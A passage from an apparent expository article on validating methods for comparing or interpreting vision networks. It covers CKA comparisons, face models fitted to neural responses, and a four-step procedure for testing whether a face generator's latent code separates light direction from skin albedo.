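Neither method was reliable for the broader question of whether a network uses convolution or attention. Han, Poggio and Cheung compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three known networks that were not among the candidates. The two families' CKA scores did not differ significantly for seven layers of ResNet34 and seven layers of a large vision transformer.

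The same caution applies when the best-fitting model is physically meaningful. Han, Poggio and Cheung mention a 2021 study by Chang and colleagues in which a 2D morphable model predicted neurons' responses to faces better than many other models. Fitting such a model requires matching corresponding points on different faces, and neurons have no obvious way to do this. The model's parameters may therefore describe the responses well even if the brain doesn't compute those parameters this way.

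Guo and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained a third copy of each network, used its answers in place of people's, and counted how often their comparison identified the right network. The comparison was right more often with the contested faces than with the random ones, including when they added noise to the answers.

### A checking procedure

A researcher can test a renderer-based method in the same way before applying it to an unknown network. Suppose the question is whether a face generator's latent code encodes the direction of the light separately from the albedo of the skin. A method that fails on networks with known answers can't be trusted on this one. Success is less conclusive, because the unknown network may be larger or may organise its code differently. The procedure has four steps:

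1. Plant the factors in a test network. Train a generator to draw rendered faces from a code with separate entries for light direction and albedo, then rotate the code at random so that the factors no longer line up with individual numbers. The faces should come from a more realistic renderer than the one used for fitting, with highlights and cast shadows. If both renderers were matte, the test could not reveal errors like the painted spot on the ball.

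2. Confirm that the method finds the planted factors. It should recover their directions in the code for several test networks with different random starts. When the planted light turns by 20 degrees, the fitted light should turn by about 20 degrees and the fitted albedo should stay the same. Checking only that the stated uncertainties are right on average is not enough. Ruhlmann and colleagues note that a standard test of this kind would pass a method that ignored the data and always returned the prior.

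3. Confirm that the method finds nothing in networks without the factors. One such network could draw faces under a single fixed lamp but with light and dark patches painted on the skin, to test whether the fit mistakes paint for lighting. Another could memorise faces under many lamps, with a random code for each combination of face and lamp. Its pictures would contain different light directions, but its code would have no consistent direction for turning the light. An untrained generator would be too easy a test, because it draws no faces to fit.

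4. Apply the method to the unknown generator without changing its settings. Use some images to find the direction in the code that seems to control the light, and other images to test it. Inspect the error maps, and decide beforehand how large an error makes a fit unusable. Then choose contested images on which the rival explanations disagree. If the supposed light direction really moves the lamp, a highlight on the nose should move across the skin while freckles stay in place. If it only repaints the face, the pale spot may fade or grow, but it won't move as the renderer predicts for the new lamp position.
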